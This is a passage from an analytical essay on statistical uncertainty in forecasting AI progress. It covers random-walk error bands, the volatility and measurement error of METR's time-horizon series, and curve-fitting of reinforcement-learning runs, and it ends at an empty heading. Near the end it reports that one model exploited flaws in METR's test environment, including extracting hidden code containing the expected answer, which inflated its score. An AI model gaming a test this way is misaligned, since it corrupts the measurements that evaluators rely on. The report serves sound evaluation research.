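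The variance almost doubles, which makes the band about 1.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. The effect grows with lead time. It is practically zero at a lead time of one, because the measured volatility of yearly changes already includes any carryover from the year before. At a lead time of four, the half-widths in the table rise from 9.0, 5.8, 4.8 and 3.9 to 11.3, 7.4, 6.1 and 5.1.

The corrected figures for small m are approximations, because the Student t result requires the error and the estimated volatility to be independent, and they are not when the shocks are correlated. Neighbouring changes also resemble each other, so they scatter too little around their own average. With five changes and θ = 0.63, K̂² is 18% too low on average. In Farmer and Lafond's simulations, the formula worked reasonably well above 15 changes and very well above 30. Lafond and colleagues also found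 a departure from the Student t at m = 5, most of which disappeared when they used the true variance. The corrected bands for four or eight changes are therefore probably still somewhat too narrow.

The choice of θ is also debatable. Estimates from the cost series themselves are about 0.25, which yearly averaging could explain. Many of the data are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year produces autocorrelation by itself, equivalent to a θ of up to about 0.27. This effect would be absent from scores of individual AI models on their release dates. But the drifting slopes that probably explain part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.63 could well occur in AI trends too.

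Lafond and colleagues used averages from the series, 0.23 for time trends and 0.19 for experience curves. The value that best matched their experience-curve errors was about 0.4, but it changed with the window and the maximum lead time, which they took as a sign that the model was not quite right. For a forecaster who wants a reliable band, 0.63 is the safer choice because it comes from the size of actual forecast errors, though that doesn't make it a physical property of technologies.

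The correction mainly affects the error band. When Farmer and Lafond used the latest shock to adjust the point forecast, its error shrank by only a few percent, even one year ahead.

### From solar prices to an error band

Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast is a worked example. It starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt and looks 17 years ahead, to 2030. Their 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15.

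The point forecast lowers the logarithm of the price by 0.10 × 17 = 1.70. Since e^−1.70 is 0.183, the median price is 0.183 × $0.82, or $0.15.

For the band, the future shocks contribute 17 and the misjudged slope contributes 17²/33 = 8.8, which makes 25.8. Autocorrelation with θ = 0.63 raises this to 47.4. The standard deviation of the error is therefore

$$0.15\times\sqrt{47.4}=1.03 .$$

With 33 changes, the Student t is close to the normal distribution, which Farmer and Lafond used. The half-width is 1.96 × 1.03 = 2.02 in natural log units, or a factor of about 7.5. The 95% band for 2030 runs from $0.02 to $1.13.

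The upper end is above the starting price, so the forecast leaves some chance that solar panels will not have become cheaper. An unchanged price is 1.70 above the median on the logarithmic scale, or 1.65 standard deviations, and the probability of a higher price is about 5%, which is also the figure Farmer and Lafond report. The combined record of the other technologies supports this probability, though it may seem cautious for a technology that had become cheaper by about 10% a year for three decades.

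Suppose the forecaster had only the last five changes, and that these gave the same drift and volatility. The median for 2030 is still $0.15. The future shocks still contribute 17, but the slope now contributes 17²/5 = 57.8. After the correction for autocorrelation, the total is 128 and the standard deviation is 1.70. The multiplier for four degrees of freedom is 2.776, so the half-width is 4.7, or a factor of about 110. The band runs from roughly a tenth of a cent to $17 per watt, and the probability that the price rises goes from 5% to 19%.

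At ten years the contrast is smaller but still large. The band is a factor of about 4 with 33 changes and about 19 with five. Having only five changes roughly doubles the band's width on the logarithmic scale, which roughly squares the factor. The larger standard deviation and the larger multiplier each account for about half of this widening. The choice of θ matters much less. Lowering it from 0.63 to 0.23 reduces the ten-year factor with 33 changes from 4.2 to 3.5.

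Giving both forecasters the same K makes the one with the short series look better off than they are. Solar prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, and Farmer and Lafond attribute the fairly wide band in part to that episode. Five calm years of data would not have included such a large deviation. The Student t distribution accounts for this kind of luck on average over many series, but a forecaster with one short series can't tell whether those years were unusually calm or unusually volatile.

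### Why bands around a fitted line are too narrow

Most published trend lines instead come from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the data. The analyst then bases the error band on the scatter of the residuals, the distances between the points and the line. This is correct if the trend is fixed and the noise is independent, so that one point's deviation from the line doesn't affect the next. If shocks are permanent, the band can be badly wrong.

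The teaching note *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals* compares the two models when the slope and the noise are known exactly. The variance of the forecast error is the same at every lead time for a fixed line with independent noise, but grows in proportion to lead time for a random walk. In the note's simulated example, both series rise by 1.0 per step with a noise standard deviation of 2. Twenty-five steps ahead, the 95% band is ±3.9 for the fixed line and ±19.6 for the random walk. According to the note, most economists consider the constant band too optimistic, especially for distant forecasts.

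In practice analysts must also estimate the line, and the textbook regression band widens with lead time to allow for that. The band is still too narrow if the series is a random walk, because the fitted line captures some of the random movement as if it were trend. Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied random walks with no trend. A line fitted to such a series explained about 44% of the variation (an R² of 0.44), regardless of sample length. The residuals varied only about 14% as much as the original series, so a forecaster who judges uncertainty by the residuals leaves most of it out of the band. Standard tests also usually indicate a trend where none exists.

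With nine data points and a lead time of four, the regression band extends 3.5 residual standard deviations in either direction. If the series is a random walk, the residual standard deviation is typically about 0.86K, so the band extends about 3.0K, compared with 5.8K in the table. A band labelled 95% would then contain the outcome closer to 70% of the time.

Even without permanent shocks, residuals tend to understate forecast errors, because the analyst chose the line to make the residuals small. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies that found residual-based intervals too narrow.

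A high R² does not justify a narrow error band. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), METR reported an R² of 0.98 for the regression of task time horizons on release dates and took it as strong evidence of exponential growth. The regression also treated each estimated time horizon as exact. R² mainly measures the size of the total change relative to the scatter around the line. A random walk with the drift and volatility of solar prices typically yields an R² of about 0.95 over 33 years, yet the error band ten years ahead spans a factor of three in either direction, even before any correction for autocorrelation. A high R² can rule out the possibility that nothing has changed, but it is of little use for predicting the next few years.

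Resampling doesn't capture all the uncertainty in a trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits straight lines to the logarithm of METR's time horizons for leading models, one starting in 2019 and another in 2023, and extends them to horizons of a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a work year. To get a band, it resamples the models 10,000 times and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles of the resulting paths and of the dates when they reach each horizon. It warns that the bands omit the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks and that the dates hold only if the trend continues.

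The band leaves out permanent shocks as well. Resampling models one by one treats each as an independent reading of a fixed line and ignores their order, so a shock that lifted all later models looks like several separate successes. The percentiles also show only where the line might lie, and leave out the scatter of new models around it. With nine points and a lead time of four, omitting this scatter makes the band about a quarter narrower, even if the trend is in fact a fixed line.

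However, the random-walk formula can exaggerate long-run uncertainty, because it treats temporary measurement errors as permanent. If one model's time horizon comes out too high because of the choice of tasks, the next model's need not. METR's intervals for single models are wide, so a good part of the movement from one model to the next may be noise of this kind. Suppose the true path were straight and all the scatter came from measurement, with standard deviation σ. With nine points and a lead time of four, the formula would give a band of about ±8σ, when the correct band would be ±3.5σ.

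A forecaster who knows the variance of the measurement errors can subtract twice that variance from K̂², because each change contains the errors of two readings. With only a few data points, the result is very noisy and can be negative.

A short series can't show which model fits it better. Formal tests for a random walk have little power on 15 or 20 points, so Farmer and Lafond relied on forecasting performance instead. On average, the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than lines fitted by regression, especially at short lead times. That is a reason to start from the random walk and narrow the band only when there is separate evidence on measurement error.

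### What the formula leaves out

R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) distinguishes four sources of forecast uncertainty: the random shocks, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the past data will continue. Most software covers only the shocks. Snyder, Ord and Koehler's *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* examines the usual "plug-in" shortcut, which treats the estimated parameters as if they were the true ones. Farmer and Lafond's formula covers the shocks and the parameters, and does so exactly for a random walk with drift. It doesn't cover the choice of model or whether the process will continue.

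The choice of model matters most at long lead times. The formula assumes that the trend stays a straight line in logarithms, so it attaches no probability to the trend flattening into an S-shaped curve. In other cases the random walk makes the band too wide. The installation cost of wind farms fluctuates around a constant level, and Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast it with a model in which about half of each deviation disappears within a year. Forecast errors for such a series stop growing after a few years, but a random-walk band would keep widening.

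Farmer and Lafond checked two ways the shocks might be worse than assumed. If extreme shocks were more common than under a normal distribution, errors would rise mostly at short lead times, but the hindcasts showed little sign of this. If shocks stayed correlated for a very long time, errors would grow faster with lead time than the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond had thought such correlations quite likely, but the measured errors didn't grow that way.

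It is harder to judge whether the process will continue, because the formula treats μ and K as fixed. Setting θ to 0.63 partly allows for breaks like those in the hindcasts but not for larger ones, and five data points can't be used to estimate how likely a larger break is.

AI data also fit the formula's assumptions less well than yearly prices do. Models appear at irregular intervals, which is fairly easy to correct for. A random walk accumulates half the yearly variance over half a year, and the span of the series in years replaces m in the slope term. A series of record-setting models includes only improvements, so its changes are all positive and not normally distributed. Their scatter may also understate how unevenly the underlying ability to build better models develops.

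In the formula, m counts independent changes, which may be fewer than the data points. Baumgärtner and Farmer had solar installation costs for 42 countries, but the costs moved together so closely that the data contained only about five independent pieces of information. Removing the global average raised that number to about 15. Related AI models probably overlap in a similar way, so twenty of them may justify a band closer to the one in the m = 8 column than to the one in the m = 16 column.

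Finally, the forecaster usually chooses the window after looking at the data. Starting the line where the recent trend looks straightest makes K̂ small, and the Student t multiplier allows only for a K̂ that is small by chance. The starting date should be based on something other than the shape of the curve, such as when a new training method came into use.

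## How long must a new trend run before its slope is known?

AI companies release models often, so a new training regime soon has a fair number of data points. But if shocks are permanent, more frequent releases barely improve the estimate of the slope, and only a longer series helps. Judging by other technologies, it takes about nine years for the typical error in the slope to fall to a quarter of the slope itself.

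### More models, same slope

Suppose the best available model has a task time horizon of 10 minutes at the start of a two-year period and 160 minutes at the end. That is four doublings in two years, a drift of 1.39 a year. In a random walk with drift, this is the best estimate whether companies released three models in between or thirty. As Farmer and Lafond note, the calculation needs only two points. The others can't improve it, because once the start and the end are known, the route between them depends on the volatility and carries no further information about the drift. After T years, the standard error of the slope (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is

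$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat\mu)=\frac{K}{\sqrt T},$$

where K is the yearly volatility. The number of points doesn't appear in it.

In a trend with independent noise, by contrast, a line fitted through many points averages the errors out. For n evenly spaced points, each with an error of standard deviation σ,

$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat\mu)\approx\frac{\sqrt{12}\;\sigma}{T\sqrt n}.$$

Here, four times as many points over the same period halve the error in the slope. If releases continue at the same pace, doubling the length of the series cuts the error by a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.4 in a random walk.

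The table compares the two for a series that covers exactly two years. The last column shows that, in a random walk, the additional points do make the volatility estimate more precise.

| Data points in two years | Slope error, random walk | Slope error, independent noise | 95% range for K, as a multiple of its estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.71 K | 0.63 σ | 0.57 to 3.7 |
| 9 | 0.71 K | 0.52 σ | 0.66 to 2.0 |
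| 17 | 0.71 K | 0.40 σ | 0.74 to 1.5 |
| 33 | 0.71 K | 0.29 σ | 0.80 to 1.3 |

A better estimate of K is useful because it removes much of the extra width that the band formula adds for short series. It makes the estimate of the slope's uncertainty more precise, but the slope itself remains poorly known.

Regression software assumes independent noise, so the standard error it reports for the slope shrinks with every added point. If the series is a random walk, the true slope error is about five times the reported one for a line fitted through 17 points in two years, and about seven times for 33 points.

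METR's interval for its own trend has a related limitation. The January 2026 revision puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. That is a drift of about 1.9 a year with a standard error of roughly 10%. METR computes the interval by resampling the tasks and runs while keeping the sequence of models fixed. The interval therefore shows how much the slope might change with different tasks, but it doesn't account for the possibility that developers could have released better or worse models in those years.

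### Telling the two models apart

In principle, the data can show which model is right. With independent noise around a fixed line, a point that lies too high produces a large rise followed by a small rise or a fall, so successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. The correlation is zero in a plain random walk and +0.45 in one with the carryover that Farmer and Lafond needed to match their forecast errors. Comparing changes over short and long intervals also helps, because their scatter grows with the length of the interval in a random walk but stays the same around a fixed line.

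With ten changes, the standard error of the correlation between successive changes is about 0.3, so −0.5 and zero are less than two standard errors apart. AI data are also likely to mix permanent shocks from the models with temporary errors from the tests. If yearly volatility is 0.8 and measurement error is 0.2, both plausible for METR's series, quarterly readings would have an expected correlation of −0.17. Distinguishing that from zero would take about 140 quarters, or 35 years.

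More frequent readings don't solve this. Over a month the models change little but the measurement error is just as large, so the correlation between successive changes approaches −0.5 and the series looks more and more like a fixed line with noise. But the permanent shocks still determine the slope error over several years. To see them, a forecaster has to look at changes over long intervals, and a two-year series contains only two separate one-year changes.

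A good fit doesn't establish even the shape of the trend. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four different growth curves to the data from METR's January 2026 suite, using a single statistical model of tasks and AI systems. The four curves fit about equally well and have nearly the same calibration, but they give very different forecasts. In a reply, a METR researcher objected that the data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably count against some of them. The objection is fair, and it supports using a longer time span.

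The remaining option is to use evidence from technologies with longer records. The random walk forecast those technologies better than a fitted line did, so it is the more sensible starting assumption for a new AI series, even though we can't confirm this from the series itself.

### Waiting times from other technologies

How long the wait lasts depends on the ratio of volatility to drift. Across the 53 technologies, the straight-line fit of Farmer and Lafond was

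$$K\approx 0.02+0.76\,|\mu| .$$

Dividing the slope error by the slope gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{SE}(\hat\mu)}{|\mu|}\approx\frac{0.76}{\sqrt T}+\frac{0.02}{|\mu|\sqrt T}.$$

For anything that improves quickly, the second term is negligible, and the first doesn't depend on the speed of progress. By this relation, the slope can't be known any sooner when progress is faster, because the wobble around the trend is larger in the same proportion as the improvement.

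The next table is calculated from Farmer and Lafond's relation, but they do not report these results themselves. The right-hand column also includes the carryover between years, using their value of θ = 0.63.

| Length of series | Slope error as a share of the slope | With carryover between years |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 76% | 76% |
| 2 years | 54% | 65% |
| 4 years | 38% | 49% |
| 9 years | 25% | 34% |
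| 16 years | 19% | 26% |

About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so after two years the measured slope could be anywhere from zero to twice the true slope, even before allowing for carryover. After four years, it should be between about 0.25 and 1.75 times the true slope. With carryover, reaching a standard error of 25% takes 17 years instead of nine.

These figures are averages over technologies that differ a lot. Among the five fastest-improving, the ratio of volatility to drift was about 0.5 for transistors and hard disks, 0.8 for memory chips and laser diodes, and 1.0 for DNA sequencing. Those five largely determine the slope of the fitted line, because the other 48 cluster at low speeds. Refitting the line to the published table without DNA sequencing lowers the coefficient from 0.76 to about 0.56, which would nearly halve every waiting time. However,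 Farmer and Lafond's filter for significant improvement removed the cases with a high ratio, so the line probably gives waiting times that are slightly too short for slow technologies.

AI lies well outside the range in any case: task time horizons have grown by about 1.9 log units a year since 2023, against 0.84 for DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curved relation, in which volatility rises less than in proportion to speed:

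$$K\approx 0.51\,|\mu|^{0.72}.$$

Within their data, the two relations are hard to tell apart. At a drift of 1.9, the straight line gives a volatility of 1.5, which makes the slope error after two years 54% of the slope. The curve gives a volatility of 0.8 and an error of 30%. No theory supports either relation, so there is no principled way to choose between them.

### How volatile is METR's series?

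Alternatively, the volatility can be estimated roughly from the AI series itself, using METR's published time horizons. The longest horizon to date, sampled every three months from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2025, gives 12 values that rise from 3.5 minutes to about six and a half hours. The drift between the endpoints is 1.7 natural-log units a year. METR's regression gives 1.9, partly because it puts less weight on the flat beginning.

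The quarterly changes imply a yearly volatility of about 0.8, which is close to the curved relation (0.75 at this speed) and well below the straight line (1.3). Half-year changes imply 1.0 to 1.1, but longer intervals would give a lower figure if the series were a fixed line with independent noise. Successive quarterly changes also have a correlation of nearly +0.6, so a single fixed line since 2023 describes the series poorly.

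The record barely moved in the first year, rose about fivefold over the next six months, and then climbed at a very steady pace.

Starting the series at o1-preview in September 2024 reverses the conclusion. The drift becomes 2.4 a year, in line with the sixfold rise in nine months that METR (2026) reports in a January note on the limits of its measure. The yearly volatility drops to about 0.2, a twelfth of the drift, and the correlation between successive changes turns strongly negative, as it would if the points scattered around a fixed line. Five changes are far too few for that correlation to be reliable. But the two windows overlap and use the same measurements, yet support opposite models, which clearly shows that the series is too short to choose between them.

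Luck alone is unlikely to explain the volatility estimate of 0.2. If the true volatility were about 1.0, as the curved relation predicts for this speed, five changes would give an estimate this low less than one time in 200. AI progress may be steadier than progress in the older technologies. Several companies compete for each record, so a setback at one may not show, and they have raised their spending on compute every year.

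The trend may also look smooth only because the window starts just after the largest jump in the series. One can often find a smooth stretch in a volatile series by cutting it at a convenient place. The start of the new regime is a good independent reason to cut there, but nobody can tell from five calm quarters when the next jump will come.

The estimated slope error depends heavily on this choice. Over the 15 months from September 2024 to December 2025, a volatility of 0.2 gives an error of 7% of the slope, the 0.8 from the longer window gives 30%, and the straight-line relation gives 68%. The 30% figure seems the most reasonable to use, because it comes from AI data that include one change of pace. With a drift of 2.4, a range of two standard errors either way puts the doubling time between about two months and nearly nine.

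### Errors that neighbouring models share

The small scatter in quarterly changes since late 2024 is even more surprising given METR's own error estimates. In its January revision, METR estimates 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, with an interval of 117 to 480. Both intervals correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.36 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 1.4. If the models had independent errors of this size, quarterly changes would scatter by about 0.5, but they scattered by only 0.1.

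Most of the error must therefore be common to neighbouring models, which makes sense because they all attempt the same tasks. If the two-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, every model at that level gets too high a reading. These shared errors keep the curve smooth, but its slope can still be wrong. GPT-4's reading depends mainly on short tasks and Opus 4.5's on long ones, so the errors at the two ends of the series can differ a good deal.

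METR's estimate of the slope changed when it revised its task suite in January. The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which makes the slope 26% steeper, although the models had not changed. METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Both suites produced a tidy trend, so how well the data fit a trend did not help in choosing between the slopes.

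Some of the error is specific to individual models. METR also moved its tests to different software and ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o's reading fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Across the five models, the differences suggest an error of about 0.2 per reading, though part of this is a real sensitivity to how the software prompts a model.

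Measurement error's contribution to the endpoint slope falls as 1/T, while that of permanent shocks falls only as 1/√T. With an error of 0.36 at each end and a volatility of 0.8, the shocks dominate after about five months. If the true volatility is only 0.2, measurement error remains the larger problem for more than six years. So if the recent series is as calm as it looks, the main source of uncertainty in the slope is measurement error in the tests.

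### The newest readings are the weakest

When a slope depends on the first and last points, errors in those points affect the slope, and the last point is usually the worst measured. In March 2026, Alexander Barry examined for METR how much the readings depend on reasonable choices by the analyst. The analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model with a time horizon of just under 12 hours, because it was closest to the end of the task suite.

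Barry considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours, but there are only about 230 of them, and many are variants of one another. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which the best models were moving through in 2025.

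A few tasks can therefore change an estimate a lot. When Barry used only the tasks that METR has kept private, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about seven. Almost all of the difference came from a few public research-engineering tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry guesses that the drop is noise from using a small number of tasks.

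The shape of the fitted curve can also skew the estimate. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the standard curve fits those failures by becoming shallower, which raises its 50% point. When Barry recalculated the result as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change made its record strictly better.

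The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data usually are. In one calculation, correcting for this lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 7.6 hours but hardly changed the estimates for models before Opus 4.5. Barry calls the size of the correction very uncertain and can't rule out that it is zero.

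Nearly all these adjustments lower the estimates for the newest models more than those for older ones, which flattens the trend line. Replacing 12 hours with 7.6 reduces the slope since o1-preview by about 12%. That is less than the 30% from permanent shocks, but most of the other corrections also reduce the slope, and waiting for more models on the same suite won't average them out.

Cheating has made the problem much worse. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.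 The lowest and highest estimates are over four and a half doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at the average pace since 2023. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Combining many benchmarks makes an estimate less dependent on any one suite, but the error is still large relative to a year's progress. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its capabilities index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the interval is about 1.4 doublings wide, compared with 2.1 doublings for Opus 4.5 in METR's series.

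### Records, relatives and missing tasks

Keeping only record-setting models makes a series look steadier than the field it describes. In the spring of 2026, METR measured time horizons of just under six hours for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, less than half the figure for the older Opus 4.6. A series of records omits both models, and so leaves out some of the bad luck that should count towards the volatility.

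Records are also biased upwards. When several models are about equally good, the one with the luckiest reading sets the record. If each reading has an independent error of 0.2, the highest reading among four equal models is on average about 23% too high. This bias grows if the number of competitive models grows, but over three years the growth adds only a few percent to the slope.

METR warns against treating its list as a full account of the most capable models. In spring 2026, it included no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

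Many of the points are close relatives. METR's series since 2023 includes three versions of GPT-4, two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two of o1. The first two versions of GPT-4 had time horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. A second release from the same pretrained base shows how much further training can get out of that base, but it says little about whether the next base will keep up the pace. Under independent noise, n points in groups of g, with a correlation ρ inside each group, are worth only

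$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(g-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Fourteen models in pairs with a correlation of 0.8 count as about eight. In a random walk the slope is unaffected, since it never used the extra points, but small steps between related models make the estimated volatility too low.

The most damaging weakness is that tests run out of hard tasks. The suite that METR used until November 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026, METR could say only that the time horizon was probably at least 16 hours, the point beyond which the suite's measurements are unreliable. This lower bound is a poor endpoint for estimating the trend's slope.

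A forecaster can end the series at the last record-setting model with a usable reading, Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By December 2026 the new regime is 27 months old, but this series covers only the first 17. With a volatility of 0.8 and a drift of 2.4, the slope error is 28% of the slope, compared with 22% for the full period. The forecaster can instead continue the series on METR's new suite, which, Newsroom America reports, adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. That recovers the lost months only if the older models take the new tests too. Otherwise the trend line combines results from two different suites, and the January revision changed the slope by 26% with a much smaller change of tasks.

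## Can the early part of a reinforcement learning run predict the rest?

Outsiders need years of data on record-setting models to estimate a trend over time, but a laboratory can collect dozens of test scores from a single training run within weeks. In stable runs that had already begun to level off, curves fitted to such scores have correctly predicted performance at two to three times the compute used for the fit. Scores from before a run levels off are much less useful, because the early part of an S-shaped curve contains almost no information about its ceiling.

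### Why early points do not fix the ceiling

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic,

$$y(t)=\frac{A}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}},$$

where A is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint at which y has reached half of A, and k sets the steepness. Well before the midpoint, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, so

$$y(t)\approx A\,e^{-kt_0}\,e^{kt}.$$

Early in the run, the curve grows exponentially at rate k. Data from this stage determine the product of A and e^(−kt₀), but not the ceiling A and the midpoint t₀ separately. A curve with twice the ceiling and a midpoint one doubling time later looks the same this early.

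Around the midpoint, the curve is close to a straight line:

$$y(t)\approx \frac{A}{2}+\frac{Ak}{4}\,(t-t_0).$$

Between 27% and 73% of its ceiling, a logistic curve is nearly straight, departing from a line by less than 2% of the ceiling. A line has only a level and a slope, which are not enough to determine the curve's three unknowns. Estimating the ceiling therefore requires data from the bend above the midpoint.

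Suppose two curves both start at 1. The first has a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate k of 0.5 per month, and the second has a ceiling of 400 and a k of 0.484. Over the first five months, both rise to about 11 and never differ by much more than 2%, so a forecaster whose measurements have an error of a few percent can't tell which is right. After that, the first can still grow by a factor of 9 and the second by a factor of 36.

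### Pass rate as a function of compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such curves to reinforcement learning runs on mathematics problems. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The equation is

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start and R_C the pass rate after compute C. It has three fitted parameters. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is a logistic with k = B, so it has the same problem with the ceiling.

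The next table compares two invented runs that both start at a pass rate of 30%. One has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1.5 and a midpoint at 8,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 90%, with B = 1.24 and a midpoint at 19,000.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate, ceiling 60% | Pass rate, ceiling 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 31.3% | 31.5% |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 33.5% |
| 4,000 | 37.8% | 37.6% |
| 8,000 | 45.0% | 45.3% |
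| 16,000 | 52.2% | 56.8% |
| 32,000 | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| 64,000 | 58.7% | 79.1% |

Up to 8,000 GPU-hours, the two runs differ by at most 0.3 percentage points at the listed values, although one has 15 points left to gain and the other has 45. Khatri and colleagues score each checkpoint on 1,000 problems with 16 attempts per problem, which leaves a sampling error of up to 0.4 points, so a single test could not distinguish the runs. Combining results from many checkpoints would work better, but only if the true curve followed the equation almost exactly. By 16,000 GPU-hours, the gap is almost five points, which is easy to detect.

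Khatri and colleagues test the model every 100 training steps and usually leave the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, out of the fit. The score climbs quickly and almost linearly during that time and only later follows the S-curve. They chose the cutoff by trial and found that a later one left too few points and an earlier one often added noise. To fit the curve, they try ceilings from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, combine each with 100 possible midpoints, and keep the combination with the smallest squared error.

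### What the 100,000 GPU-hour run tested

In the main test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters using ScaleRL, their recipe of existing algorithms and settings. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and scores closely followed that curve when they continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely matched the scores up to 45,000. The forecasts also held over a doubling of compute in shorter runs that each left out one component of the recipe, and in runs with longer answers, larger batches or a mixture of mathematics and code.

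This is a good record, but the main test was easier than doubling the compute makes it sound. With the fitted midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours and B of 1.70, the equation gives 93% of the model's total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The total gain can't exceed 0.645, so the predicted rise over the second half of the run was at most three percentage points. A forecast of no further change would have missed by little more than that. For Scout, the same calculation gives 90% of the gain at the end of the fitted range and 98% at the end of the run. The tests therefore support forecasts made once a run has clearly begun to flatten, but they don't show how well the method works before the midpoint.

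The choice of equation also mattered a great deal. Researchers usually fit pretraining curves with a power law, which here takes the form

$$R_C=A-\frac{D}{C^B}.$$

Khatri and colleagues fitted the power law to the same run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The power law gave the right result only when they fitted it to the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, where it and the S-curve are nearly the same. The S-curve gave 0.645 from either starting point, which is a strong argument for it. But the evidence that the power law was wrong came from the rest of the run, which a forecaster at 50,000 GPU-hours would not have had.

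To judge how much the ceiling varies by chance, Khatri and colleagues trained three separate models with the same recipe. The fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, and the researchers adopted ±0.02 as the error margin. Three runs are very few for estimating this variation. If the three ceilings were evenly spaced over that range, their standard deviation would be 0.015, and the Student t method would give a 95% band of about ±0.07 for a fourth run. Even ±0.02 is large compared with the gain left to predict in the main run, where the score at 50,000 GPU-hours was at most 0.045 below the ceiling. The margin also holds only if the S-curve is the right equation.

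All these fits concern held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on outside tests generally rose with the held-out scores, but in runs with small batches, the outside scores stagnated early while the held-out scores kept improving. A forecast that is accurate for the held-out problems can therefore still be wrong about the ability people care about.

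### Early leaders and unstable runs

A recipe that is ahead early may have the lower ceiling. ScaleRL made half of its eventual gain within about 2,500 GPU-hours with the standard limit on answer length, but took about 11,300 when Khatri and colleagues allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). By their fitted values, the standard run had made 79% of its eventual gain at 5,000 GPU-hours, and the long-answer run only 18%. But the long-answer run had a higher ceiling (0.645 compared with 0.610) and eventually overtook the standard run. Larger batches also slowed early progress and raised the ceiling, so choosing a recipe by comparing short runs would have been a mistake in both cases.

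Some changes that moved the ceiling look like minor technical details. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues wrote in slides for a 2026 conference that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

So a fitted ceiling describes one combination of model, data and recipe. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a review of this research, uses the equation to interpret results, not as a universal law. The factors it lists as able to move the ceiling include the training data, the quality of the program that checks the answers, the context and the model's architecture. If a laboratory changes any of these, the next run may follow a different curve. A run that levels off at 65% is therefore weak evidence that RLVR as a whole is approaching a limit.

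Some runs also break down, which the equation can't represent because its curve only rises. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one modelled on DeepSeek's after about 6,000. They often traced the instability to answers that exceeded the length limit. Once the limit cut off 10 to 15% of answers, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. With another training method, several runs of the 8-billion-parameter model suddenly got worse partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed those runs but didn't work on Scout.

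The successful forecasts come from stable recipes, and the only sure way to find out whether a recipe is stable is to run it. The hindcasts have a similar selection problem, because their samples leave out technologies that failed early. Laboratories can at least watch for warning signs. ScaleRL cut off fewer than 5% of answers during more than 90% of training on the smaller model, so a rising share would be a reason to distrust the extrapolated curve.

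### Two laws that fit the same points

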